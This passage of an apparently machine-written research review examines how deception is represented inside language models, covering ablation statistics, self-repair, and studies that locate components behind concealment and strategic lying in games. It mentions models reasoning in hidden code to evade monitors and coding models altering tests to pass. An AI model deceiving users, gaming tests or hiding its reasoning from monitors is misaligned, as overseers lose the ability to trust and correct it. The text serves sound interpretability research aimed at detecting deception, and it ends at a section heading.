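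**General abilities.** The model may have no part specific to deception and instead deceive with the same abilities it uses to explain, plan and negotiate. *Deep Deceptiveness* argues for this possibility. If a false statement would help a system reach its goal, that is a fact about the world, and a system good at exploiting useful facts will tend to exploit this one too. No single step in its reasoning has to look deceptive. For example, the assistant might predict that the user will stop the work after a true report, look for a reply that keeps the work going, and choose a false one.

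Different situations may trigger different narrow rules that have in common only that they mislead people. The extreme case is a lookup table of questions and replies. A classifier trained on some of the misleading replies could not recognize the others, because nothing inside the table distinguishes them from the rest. No real model is a complete table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible inputs of just 20 tokens, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. But Smith and colleagues note that a system can be partly like a table, and they expect low-level forms of deception to use separate mechanisms by default.

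The hypotheses make different predictions:

| | New situations | Long tasks | Removing parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | Deception carries over, and so does a detector of the mechanism | The same internal signal returns whenever the model deceives | Deception falls in every situation, with little other damage |
| General abilities | Deception appears wherever the model can work out that it pays | The model adapts its story, and loses track of it about as often as it loses track of other long tasks | Deception falls only if some honest ability gets worse too |
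| Separate rules | Deception appears only in situations that resemble those the rules cover | The story breaks down when a question falls outside the rules | Deception falls in one kind of situation and continues in others |

The predictions about new situations cover both whether the model deceives and whether a detector catches it. A model with general abilities could deceive in a situation nobody had imagined, and a detector of some supposed deception feature could miss it. A detector that compared the model's beliefs with its statements would be more likely to catch it.

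Separate rules are likely to fail over a long task because small gaps in coverage accumulate. If the rules keep up a false story with a probability of 90% at each question, and the failures are independent, the story survives 20 questions only 12% of the time. Smith and colleagues observe that models trained to lie often make little effort to hide it and confess when asked whether they have just lied. They take this as a sign that the deception isn't very strategic. But consistent lying is less informative than inconsistent lying, because a model's false statements become part of the text it reads for every later token, and an ordinary tendency to agree with earlier text could keep the story going.

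Removing parts of a model distinguishes the hypotheses best if researchers also test honest behavior. Suppose that ablating some neurons halves the rate of false reports about tests. Researchers can then check whether the model still bluffs in negotiations and adjusts explanations to what a user already knows. If it bluffs less but explains as well as before, the neurons probably belong to a mechanism shared across kinds of deception. If it bluffs less and explains worse, the ablation has damaged a general ability. If neither changes, the neurons may implement a rule for that one situation, though other parts of the model could have compensated.

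Mixtures are possible and perhaps more likely than any pure case. In Llama3-8B, the important neurons for different arithmetic operators overlap, but each operator also has some that are not shared. Different kinds of deception could overlap in the same way. Separate rules could also feed into one shared signal, just as many neurons with different rules promote the same answer in arithmetic. A researcher who removed that signal would see deception fall in every situation and might conclude that a single mechanism produced it, even though different parts of the model had triggered it in each situation.

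### How searching for deception differs from searching for arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues knew exactly which task they were studying and could check every answer. A search for the parts behind deception starts with fewer advantages:

| | Arithmetic | Deception | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | One correct answer | Researchers dispute which outputs count | Any mechanism is harder to find |
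| Examples | About half a million possible additions | Few natural cases | Any mechanism is harder to find |
| Contrasts | Only the numbers or the operator change | The role, topic and incentives often change together | Any mechanism is harder to find |
| Position | The answer appears in one token, after the equals sign | The decision may form over many tokens | Any mechanism is harder to find, but written reasoning favors a shared one |
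| Range of situations | Two numbers up to 1,000 | Open-ended | Favors a shared mechanism or general abilities over separate rules |

#### Disputed labels

A false statement that benefits a model may have nothing to do with deception. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips two coins. One determines whether it trades on inside information, and the other whether it says it will admit this to the user. In a quarter of the runs, the system trades and says it will hide the trade. A researcher judging by outputs alone would call these runs deceptive, but the result of the second coin doesn't depend on the first coin, the user or any advantage to the system.

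Shkolnikov describes four ways in which researchers can misread a model's output, and three of them bear directly on a search for mechanisms:

- **The model may not have decided when it seems to have.** Suppose that a user asks a model to choose a secret number and reply only "DONE", then later asks for the number. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token until that last question, the model is in the same state in every run. When it then samples the final answer at random, it may say 7 in one run and 3 in another, so it can't have been holding a different number in each. In the same way, a model's later explanation of a lie doesn't show that it had that reason earlier.
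- **The output may not be what the model favored.** If a model gives the truth a probability of 70% and a lie 30%, random sampling will produce the lie in three runs out of ten. The logits favored the truth every time.
- **The model may favor a falsehood for some other reason.** A model that denies a trade it made protects its gains, while a model that admits to a trade it never made gains nothing. If it favors both falsehoods equally, the advantage probably isn't the cause.

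The fourth error is to assume that a model invented a deceptive strategy when the prompt or the training data supplied it. The strategy's origin matters for judging the model's goals but matters less for locating the mechanism, since a strategy learned from stories is still computed somewhere in the network. When sampling produces a lie that the logits did not favor, the user is still misled, but a researcher who labels that run as deceptive and looks for its cause inside the model may be looking for something that isn't there.

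Smith and colleagues add two difficulties that come from the scenario. A model that plays a secret agent guarding a bunker may be acting a part as instructed, without aiming to create a false belief in anyone. A prompt can also sometimes change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its usual answer may still be honest. If a set of examples mixes lies, acting and changed beliefs, researchers may find a mechanism for only one of these, or an average of several.

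#### Few examples and poor contrasts

There are 501,501 additions in which both operands and the result lie between 0 and 1,000. Nikankin and colleagues needed only 100 prompts per operator to find the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it, and they could replace any prompt that the model got wrong. Researchers on deception have to write scenarios, in which the model may just be playing a role, or wait for cases to occur in real use. Real cases can have explanations other than deception. When a coding model changes a test so that its program passes, it may have learned that this is rewarded, without considering what anyone will believe. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models at the time did not deceive strategically in natural settings.

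Researchers can also train a model to deceive, but the training may produce a reflex rather than a strategy. Locating that reflex, even exactly, could reveal little about how a model that deceives strategically would work.

Deception is also harder to isolate with activation patching, which finds only the components that respond to differences between two prompts. In the arithmetic study, the prompts differed only in their numbers and operator. A prompt that leads to deception often differs from one that leads to an honest answer in the character the model plays, the pressure it is under and the topic. Patching between the two would find the components that handle these differences, as well as any that handle deception.

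#### Reasoning over many tokens

In the arithmetic study, the answer was a single token, so the researchers knew where to look for it. A model that reasons before it replies may produce hundreds of sentences, and a lie at the end may follow from a decision near the beginning. *The Point of No Return* looks for that decision by stopping the reasoning after each sentence, sampling many continuations and counting how many end in deception.

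The same property of deception is also a reason to expect a shared mechanism. Smith and colleagues argue that current models need long written reasoning to carry out a complicated plan, so the plan has to pass through the text. A monitor can read it there, regardless of which neurons produced it. The written reasoning is therefore a shared mechanism at the level of the whole system, even if no feature or circuit inside the network is common to every case.

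Deception can occur in an open-ended range of situations, which also counts against the idea that it relies on separate rules. A few thousand neurons are enough for most additions of two small numbers, but no list of rules of similar size could cover every conversation in which a false statement might be useful. A model that deceived successfully in many unfamiliar situations would need something more general than a rule for each. That could be a shared mechanism for deception or a set of general abilities, and the range of situations alone doesn't show which. This argument barely applies to a model that misleads people in only a few familiar situations, where a short list of rules would be enough.

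Researchers may not always be able to look for deception in a model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues describe three ways they could lose this option. Models may become able to plan a deception within a single pass through the network, write their reasoning in a hidden code, or reason in vectors instead of words. In all three cases, the need to coordinate a long plan would still favor a shared mechanism. But researchers would have to find that mechanism in the activations, where they would face the same problems of disputed labels and few examples.

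## Why testing parts one at a time can miss a spread-out cause

Researchers often start by removing or patching one component at a time. If many components each contribute a little to a deceptive answer, every test can come out negative even though the components together cause the answer. The size of the problem depends on how researchers measure the effect and on whether the components can replace one another.

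### Two hundred small contributions

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements from a language model. Suppose that a test has failed and a programming assistant can report either "passed" or "failed". The gap $g$ is the logit of the deceptive answer, "passed", minus the logit of the honest one. It starts at −2, and 200 parts of the network each add 0.03:

$$g = -2 + 200 \times 0.03 = 4, \qquad P(\text{passed}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}} = 0.982.$$

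| Parts removed | Gap | Probability of the deceptive answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 0.9820 |
| 1 | 3.97 | 0.9815 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 200 | −2.00 | 0.12 |

Together the parts turn a mostly honest assistant into one that nearly always deceives, but removing one of them lowers the probability of deception by only about 0.0005. A researcher who samples answers with and without that part has to notice a difference of one answer in about 1,900. Suppose the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when a part does nothing. The number of answers needed in each condition is

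$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two probabilities. This comes to about a million.

The researcher could instead run each prompt twice, with and without the part, and record how much the gap changes. If the change varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the number of prompts needed is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{0.5^2}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}200.$$

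The cause is spread equally thinly in both experiments, but the second needs about 450 times fewer prompts. The choice of measurement therefore matters as much as how the cause is spread. A sampled answer shows only which answer the model chose, while the gap shows how strongly the model favored it. Sampling is also least sensitive when the model is nearly certain. On prompts where the gap is close to zero, lowering it by 0.03 changes the probability by 0.0075, and about 70,000 answers per condition would be enough to detect the change.

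Measuring the gap requires the researcher to specify a deceptive and an honest answer in advance, which is easy for "passed" and "failed" but harder for a lie that develops over several paragraphs. Testing many parts also takes more prompts, because false alarms add up. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, testing 1,000 irrelevant parts would produce about 50. Keeping the risk of any false alarm below 5% across 1,000 tests raises the number of prompts needed from 2,200 to about 6,700. A researcher who removed the right 100 parts together would need only about 30 sampled answers per condition.

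The same average can also come from parts that work in different situations. Suppose there are 200 equally common situations, and in each one a single part adds the whole 6 points while the other 199 add nothing. Removing one part still lowers the gap by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.42. The removal does nothing in 199 situations, but in the remaining one it cuts the probability of deception from 0.982 to 0.12. Researchers can distinguish such a part from one that always contributes a little by looking at the largest effects, provided that their prompts include the situation where it works. A random set of 100 prompts has a 61% chance of missing that situation.

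### Parts that can replace each other

In the illustration, each part adds the same amount whatever the others do, but parts of a real network can depend on each other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways two parts can feed a third. In an ADDER gate their effects add up, in an AND gate both parts have to work, and in an OR gate either is enough.

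The next table shows what a researcher would find when testing one of the two parts. "Removing" means disabling that part while the other works, and "restoring" means repairing it while the other stays broken.

| Gate | Output with both parts | With one part | With neither | Effect of removing | Effect of restoring | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
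| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Removing either part of an OR gate changes nothing, so a search by removal could dismiss both. The last column is the difference between the two effects. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the usual patching score, which replaces a component's activation in a working run, always contains such a term:

$$\text{effect of removing} = \text{effect of restoring} + \text{interaction}.$$

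The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the model. It tends to be small when the two prompts are nearly identical. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, by each kind of effect. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. When the prompts contained different names, the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Prompts that lead to deceptive and honest answers often differ by much more than a name, so interactions could also distort rankings based on those prompts.

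Scores for single components may also fail to predict what happens when researchers remove a group. The prompts with names come from a much-studied task in which the model has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small. Ablating those 26 lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by about 4.7. Ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.7, so removing the other 118 as well offset part of that drop.

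Testing every combination of components would reveal these dependencies, but there are too many combinations to test. A thousand components form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. At 2,200 prompts per pair, testing the pairs alone would require more than a billion comparisons.

Chen and colleagues propose running one search that removes parts and another that restores them. The first finds all the parts of AND and ADDER gates, and the second finds all the parts of OR and ADDER gates. A part that appears only in the second search therefore probably belongs to an OR gate. Comparing the searches avoids testing combinations of parts, but both searches have to be equally strict. Otherwise, part of an ADDER gate can appear in only one search, and the researchers will put it in the wrong class.

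### Self-repair

Models can also compensate somewhat for a removed part, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They removed one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with what it had produced on other prompts. They expected the logit of the model's preferred answer to fall by at least as much as the layer had directly added to it, since later layers would also lose information. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less.

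Two changes offset part of the loss. A later attention layer added more to the answer's logit than before, and some late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit to the layer's direct contribution explained 92% of the variance in the compensation.

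If the assistant in the illustration compensated for 70% of each loss, removing one part would lower the gap by 0.009 instead of 0.03. Detecting this would take about 24,000 paired prompts instead of 2,200, assuming the same variation between prompts. McGrath and colleagues measured whole layers, so the 70% figure may not apply to single neurons. But they warn that models are more likely to compensate for the loss of more important components.

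*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-repair in the task with Mary and John. Three attention heads in GPT-2 small, called name movers, play a large part in producing the right name. Removing them lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

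Gong and colleagues call such backups dormant because they matter little until the main heads fail. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be impossible to tell apart from an irrelevant component using only its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. Measuring these more precisely would not help in that case, because the researcher has to disturb another part of the model first.

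Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that some components act as counterweights that constantly oppose a signal, so removing the signal ends that opposition rather than switching anything on. Suppose a counterweight normally lowers the score of an answer by 0.8 in response to an earlier neuron. If a researcher disables that neuron, the counterweight's contribution rises from −0.8 to 0, which looks as if the counterweight had switched on to compensate.

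To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. They changed the signal of the most important neurons gradually, from its normal strength ($\lambda = 1$) through no signal ($\lambda = 0$) to the signal of the partner statement ($\lambda = -1$). They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the answer, and fitted a straight line:

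$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

A counterweight has a negative $\gamma_r$, so its contribution rises steadily as the signal gets weaker. If a backup switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay level at first and then rise. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths explained 65 to 91% of the variance in contributions at two other strengths, depending on the model.

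This is good evidence for counterweights in one task with a one-word answer. It may not cover every case of self-repair, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs favor or suppress words about truth and falsity. They also tested the heads for the Mary and John task. Of the ten heads that the intervention could reach, seven fitted the line, all as counterweights. The backups in that task were also partly active from the start, contributing 0.57 before the name movers were removed.

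A counterweight responds to even a small change in the signal, so researchers can find it without disabling anything completely, whereas a dormant backup stays hidden until the main part fails. A model can also respond to the same removal in more than one way. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that when researchers removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one by one, the backup response grew while other heads gradually stopped suppressing the copied answer.

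Components also oppose each other in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured the cosine similarity between what successive layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the similarity between neighboring layers averaged about −0.2, so on average each layer partly reversed what the previous one added. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

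This correction complicates the additive model. A part might add 0.05 to the gap while the next layer takes away 0.02 in response. The part's direct contribution is then 0.05, but removing the part changes the gap by only 0.03. Correction by the next layer can't fully explain self-repair, though, because GPT-2, one of the two families without this pattern, still shows self-repair in the Mary and John task.

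The experiments on true and false statements also suggest that not every behavior is spread across many components. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, giving one neuron the value it takes on the partner statement reduced the model's total preference for the right answers by 53%. In the other three models, doing this to two neurons reduced it by 54 to 57%. Testing one component at a time would find such neurons easily, despite the counterweights.

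### Removing parts as a group

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by examining single components only to choose a group, then testing the group as a whole. Nikankin and colleagues did this for arithmetic. When they removed all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy on prompts matching that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points.

Measuring thousands of components separately would take too long in a large model, so researchers often estimate the effects with attribution patching. If $a_i$ is a component's activation on one prompt and $a_i'$ its activation on another, the estimated effect on the gap is

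$$\hat{E}_i = (a_i' - a_i)\cdot\frac{\partial g}{\partial a_i}.$$

The derivative shows how much a tiny change in the activation would change the gap. A single backward pass gives the derivatives for all components, so the researcher doesn't have to rerun the model for each one. The estimate is exact when effects are additive, but it fails on OR gates, where a tiny change to one part has no effect as long as the other part works, so both get a score of zero.

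Suppose the 200 parts in the illustration are hidden among 1,000 candidates and the other 800 have no effect. The researcher estimates each candidate's effect from 300 prompts, with a typical error of 0.029. That is almost as large as the real effect, so no single estimate is reliable. If the errors are independent, the 200 candidates ranked highest by estimated effect will include about 94 of the real parts, while a random 200 would include about 40. Removing the highest-ranked group lowers the probability of deception from 0.98 to about 0.76, and removing the random group lowers it to about 0.94. The experiment can therefore detect a spread-out cause before anyone knows exactly which parts belong to it.

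The comparison with a random group is essential because removing 200 parts could disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to deception. But a random group is a weak control if most parts of the network do nothing. A stricter control would be a group whose removal causes as much general damage as removing the chosen group. The researcher should also test the groups on new prompts, since some parts rank highly only because of chance patterns in the first 300.

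Gong and colleagues used a control of this kind to test their method for finding backups, which removes a known group of important heads and then measures how much the effect of removing each remaining head has grown. In the Mary and John task, the method ranked a backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for removing heads one at a time and at most 67% for versions of attribution patching applied only to the intact model. Attribution patching did about as well as the new method when the researchers compared its scores before and after removing the name movers. For the control, they chose the 16 sets, out of 5,000 random sets of three heads, that were most similar to the name movers in their depth in the network and the damage caused by removing them. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, their method ranked backups correctly only 40% of the time, worse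 than chance, so the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers in particular.

Other controls were less decisive. Gong and colleagues checked whether removing the eight heads they had found, along with the name movers, had the same effect as removing the eight documented backups. The model's preference for the right name differed from the documented result by 0.99, compared with 1.24 when they removed eight random heads instead. The method did better on the full set of output probabilities, where its difference from the documented result was about a third of that for the random heads.

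The method needs only a few runs per candidate and avoids testing every pair. But it requires a first group to remove, which earlier researchers had already identified for this task. In a search for deception, a ranking could supply that group if at least some of the parts have a measurable effect alone. If every part has a perfect backup, the ranking can't identify a first group.

### Several circuits can explain the same behavior

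More than one circuit may reproduce a behavior perfectly. In an OR gate, for example, either part alone is enough to give the same output as the full network. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest fully faithful circuit keeps every part of the AND and ADDER gates but only one part of each OR gate. A search that rewards small circuits will therefore discard alternatives by design. If a model had two routes to the same deceptive answer, such a search could find only one, and disabling that route would leave the other intact.

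Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the alternative explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to describe the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 such descriptions per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

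Starting from an algorithm did not lead to a single explanation of the network. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for computing XOR and searched for neurons whose activations matched the intermediate steps. They required that changing a step in the algorithm always have the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. Both algorithms passed this test, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

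When the researchers widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000. This number fell when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, but only up to four gates. Language models are much larger, which suggests more descriptions, but they also perform far more tasks, which may suggest fewer. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears.

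Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in a connection that hardly matters, because every circuit with perfect accuracy was counted separately. Having multiple explanations is also less of a problem if researchers only want to predict or control a behavior. Two circuits for deception could both help with monitoring if each was active whenever the model deceived. Disabling the behavior is harder because researchers would have to break every route that can produce it.

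Sun and Toneva test whether two models work in the same way without first identifying what that way is, so they don't have to choose between descriptions. They make variants of one model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its method unchanged. They then check whether the original's internal activations are closer to those of its variants than to those of the second model. The score is near 1 if the variants are closer only about half of the time, in which case the two models probably share a method, and 0 if the variants are always closer.

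They first tried this on hand-built transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the designs sorted the list and two looked for duplicates. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting designs and 0.01 between the sorting and duplicate-finding designs, so the test could distinguish the broad strategies. In the Mary and John task, scores were high within the GPT-2 and Pythia families, averaging 0.73 in one and 0.92 in the other, but averaged only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. However, two of the Pythia models resembled a GPT-2 model more than expected, and it is unclear why.

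A similar comparison could show whether a small model deceives in the same way as a large one. If it does, researchers could study the small one instead. But Sun and Toneva knew from earlier work which components lay outside the circuit. For deception, researchers would have to find that out first, and if they missed a backup route, some of the variants could deceive by a different method from the original.

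## What searches for the parts behind deceptive outputs have found

In four studies, researchers looked inside language models for the parts behind false or withheld answers. In three, they found a small set: 35 components, a pair of features, and between 8 and 128 attention heads, depending on the model. In the fourth, they adjusted more than 100 features and the model almost always kept lying. In two of the studies, the prompt told the model to conceal something, and in the other two, the model played a game in which misleading another player could help it win or earn more.

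### Thirty-five components that suppress a forbidden word

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2-7b-chat, a chat model from Meta, to answer truthfully in a single word and not to say a certain forbidden word. They then asked it to complete a sentence such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". If the forbidden word is "Florida", the model can answer "California". If the forbidden word is "California", it can't follow both instructions, and it often gives a wrong answer.

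The researchers kept only facts that the model knew and on which the ban had a strong effect. Forbidding the right answer divided its odds by more than 1,000 on average, enough to take a probability of 90% to below 1%. The model usually gave its highest-ranked answer that wasn't a variant of the forbidden one. For example, if it had ranked "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis" in that order and "Football" was forbidden, it would answer "Tennis".

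To find the parts responsible, Wang and colleagues split the final residual stream into 1,057 contributions: one from the embedding, 1,024 from attention heads and 32 from MLPs. They then swapped contributions between two prompts about the same fact. Prompt $p$ forbids the right answer and prompt $q$ forbids another word. The score of component $i$ is

$$E_i = \ell\Big(r_i(p) + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(q)\Big) - \ell\Big(\sum_j r_j(q)\Big),$$

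where $r_i$ is what the component adds at the last token and $\ell$ is the logarithm of the right answer's odds. A strongly negative score means that the component suppresses the answer. After averaging the scores over many facts, the researchers swapped in the top-ranked components together. The top 35, about 3% of the total, suppressed the right answer as strongly as the ban itself. They consisted of 28 attention heads and seven MLPs. The versions of Llama-2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters needed 36 and 34 components, although they have more to choose from.

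Together, the components suppressed the answer more than the sum of their separate scores predicted. The difference was small for the first few components, especially in the two larger models. Ranking components one at a time worked well here because enough of them had a measurable effect on their own.

The full mechanism includes more than the 35 components that carry out the suppression. The score counts only what a component adds directly to the final sum, not its effect on later components. Wang and colleagues found that the suppressing heads attend fully to the forbidden word only after earlier layers add information at that word's position and at the last position.

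### Why a full description failed

A simple algorithm for this task would look up the forbidden word and lower its logit. On average, the most important heads do roughly this. The top ten gave 19.6% of their attention to the forbidden word, compared with 0.9% for the other heads, and they tended to lower the logit of whatever token they attended to.

Individual heads fit this description much less well. The most important one gave 57.1% of its attention to the forbidden word, but another of the 35 gave it only 0.04%. A head outside the 35 attended to the word more than this second head did, and had a stronger tendency to suppress what it attended to. The suppressing heads also attended more to the forbidden word when it was the right answer, so at least some of them must use information beyond the ban. Wang and colleagues could not fully work out how any of the heads selects the word it attends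 to.

The researchers did learn enough to make the model suppress a word that nobody had forbidden. One suppressing head, in layer 27, tends to attend to "California" even when another word is forbidden. When the irrelevant word "floor" was forbidden, the model gave "California" as the location of the Golden Gate Bridge with a probability of 96.3%. When the researchers also told the model that it was an obedient assistant "from California", the probability fell to 17.7% and "San Francisco" became the top answer.

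To see which components were responsible, Wang and colleagues replaced their contributions with the values from the run without the two added words:

| Components restored | Probability of "California" |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| The top head | 37.3% |
| The top three heads | 59.9% |
| The top three heads and the top four MLPs | 94.3% |

Restoring the three heads multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 7, and also restoring the four MLPs multiplied them by a further 11. The MLPs mattered a great deal, but the researchers concentrated on the heads and left the MLPs for later work.

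Wang and colleagues concluded that the model relies on messy heuristics, even though a trivial algorithm would solve the task. They said this might not apply to all models, because a more capable model might use a cleaner method, and heads and MLPs might be the wrong units for describing such a method. They also considered that some behavior may have no short description. They found no similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter model, but they had examined the heads in detail only in the smallest model, so this is weak evidence that larger models use cleaner methods.

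As in arithmetic, the heuristics occupy a small, identifiable part of the model. The study doesn't show whether all 35 components act on every fact, because the ranking is an average over many facts. The head that favors "California" suggests some components matter more for some words than others.

### Two features that keep a word hidden

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* also examines a model that conceals something because the prompt tells it to. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, a made-up word such as "xhf2l1jk", told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked what the word was. They classified a reply as deceptive whenever it did not reveal the word. Under this definition, an open refusal to answer is deceptive, even though it leads nobody to believe anything false.

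The search had four steps:

1. Existing transcoders turned each prompt into a graph of features and the connections between them.
2. The researchers began at words such as "private" and "hidden" and followed the connections towards the output.
3. Along the way they noted features with labels about secrecy, concealment or negation.
4. They kept a feature if steering it changed the model's reply from concealing the word to revealing it, or the reverse.

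This produced a list of 112 features, of which 108 are distinct because three appear more than once, sometimes under different labels. Most of the labels concern secrets, hiding or privacy. Only two contain the word "deception", and neither belongs to one of the ten most frequent features, each of which was present in 55 to 95 of the 100 test prompts.

The steering was strong. For a feature with activation $x$, the researchers changed the activation to

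$$x + 5x = 6x \quad\text{or}\quad x - 5x = -4x.$$

Negative steering therefore does much more than switch a feature off, because it pushes the model in the opposite direction at four times the feature's original strength. When the researchers did this to the ten common features together, the model revealed the word in every case where it had concealed it before. Positive steering made it conceal the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it before. Both rates were higher than those for random groups of ten other features from the list.

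In the graphs, two of the ten features had more outgoing connections than the rest. Their labels are "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", and each fed into six of the ten, compared with an average of 1.6. The researchers steered these two alone and compared them with all 28 pairs that can be formed from the other eight:

| | The two central features | Average of the 28 other pairs |
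|---|---|---|
| Negative steering: concealed words revealed | 100% | 45.8% |
| Positive steering: revealed words concealed | 17.3% | 3.7% |

The control is strict in one respect, because every feature in it had already been shown to change a reply. But it doesn't show how often equally strong steering of unrelated features, such as two about cooking, would make the model reveal the word. The study reports a p-value below 0.001 for the pair. If this comes from ranking the pair among the 28 control pairs, it is too low, because that method can't give a value much below 0.03.

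Positive steering of the ten features also made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had been concealing it. This is hard to reconcile with the features' labels, because strengthening features that simply promoted secrecy should never have this effect. Steering in either direction may be strong enough to disrupt the instruction to keep the word hidden. But a general breakdown can't explain the results, because the model has to copy an arbitrary string correctly to reveal the word.

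The two features influence whether Qwen3-4B keeps a secret when told to. Models need this ability for honest purposes, such as protecting a password. A deceptive model might use it too, but the researchers did not test the features in situations where the model misleads someone to gain an advantage.

### When a model turns towards deception

The games in *The Point of No Return* come closer to strategic deception, because nobody tells the model to conceal anything. It has information that another player lacks and a reason to mislead that player. A fixed rule labels each run:

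- **Bluff:** A player puts cards face down and claims that they have a certain rank. The claim is deceptive if any card has a different rank.
- **Maze:** A guide earns money for each instruction to an explorer who sees only part of the maze. Advice is deceptive if it leads away from the shortest path.
- **Investment:** An adviser is deceptive if it recommends the product that pays the highest commission but is worst for the client.
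- **Car sale:** A seller is deceptive if it conceals a known defect that the buyer asks about.
- **Job offer:** A candidate is deceptive if it falsely claims to have a better offer.

The rules avoid disputes over labels, but they are based on actions rather than intentions, so a guide in the maze that misreads its instructions gets the same label as one that lies. The prompts also supply part of the strategy. The car seller has to choose between disclosing the defect and concealing it, and the job candidate's list of options includes claiming a higher offer. A model that picks such an option hasn't necessarily come up with the deception itself and may just be playing a role.

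The researchers ran four models that write out their reasoning before they act. Three were versions of Qwen and Llama trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, and the fourth was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. For each model and game, they collected about 2,500 honest and 2,500 deceptive reasoning traces, or 100,000 in all.

To find where a trace turns towards deception, they cut it off after a sentence and let the model continue 50 times. If 30 continuations end in deception, the estimated probability of deception at that point is 60%. Write $\hat p(k)$ for the estimate after sentence $k$. The change that this sentence brings is

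$$\Delta_k = \hat p(k) - \hat p(k-1).$$

A commitment juncture is a sentence at which the probability of deception rises by more than 0.3. For example, a guide in the maze might consider several ways to delay the explorer and then write that going right "seems reasonable". An honest juncture is a sentence at which the probability falls by more than 0.3. With 50 continuations per estimate, the standard error of the difference between two estimates is at most about 0.1, so chance would rarely produce a change this large.

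Human readers predicted deception more often when they could see the juncture. When the text stopped just before it, a majority of readers predicted deception in 26.1% of examples and found the rest unclear. When the text included the juncture, a majority predicted deception in 78.7%.

However, most deceptive traces contain no such jump:

| Model | Deceptive traces with a jump towards deception | Honest traces with a jump towards honesty |
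|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 71.0% |

In the remaining traces, the probability may have risen in small steps, or it may have been high from the beginning. The figures for GPT-OSS-20B fit the second explanation, because a model that is already likely to deceive after reading the prompt would need a sharp change in probability to become honest, but not to deceive. The differences between games are even larger. Qwen-7B has a deceptive juncture in 81.8% of its deceptive maze traces, while Qwen-14B has one in 2.0% of its deceptive job negotiations.

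Researchers can therefore patch the moment of decision in only about a third of the deceptive traces. The search for the responsible attention heads relies on that third, so its results may not apply to deception that builds up gradually or follows directly from the prompt.

### Attention heads that matter in several games

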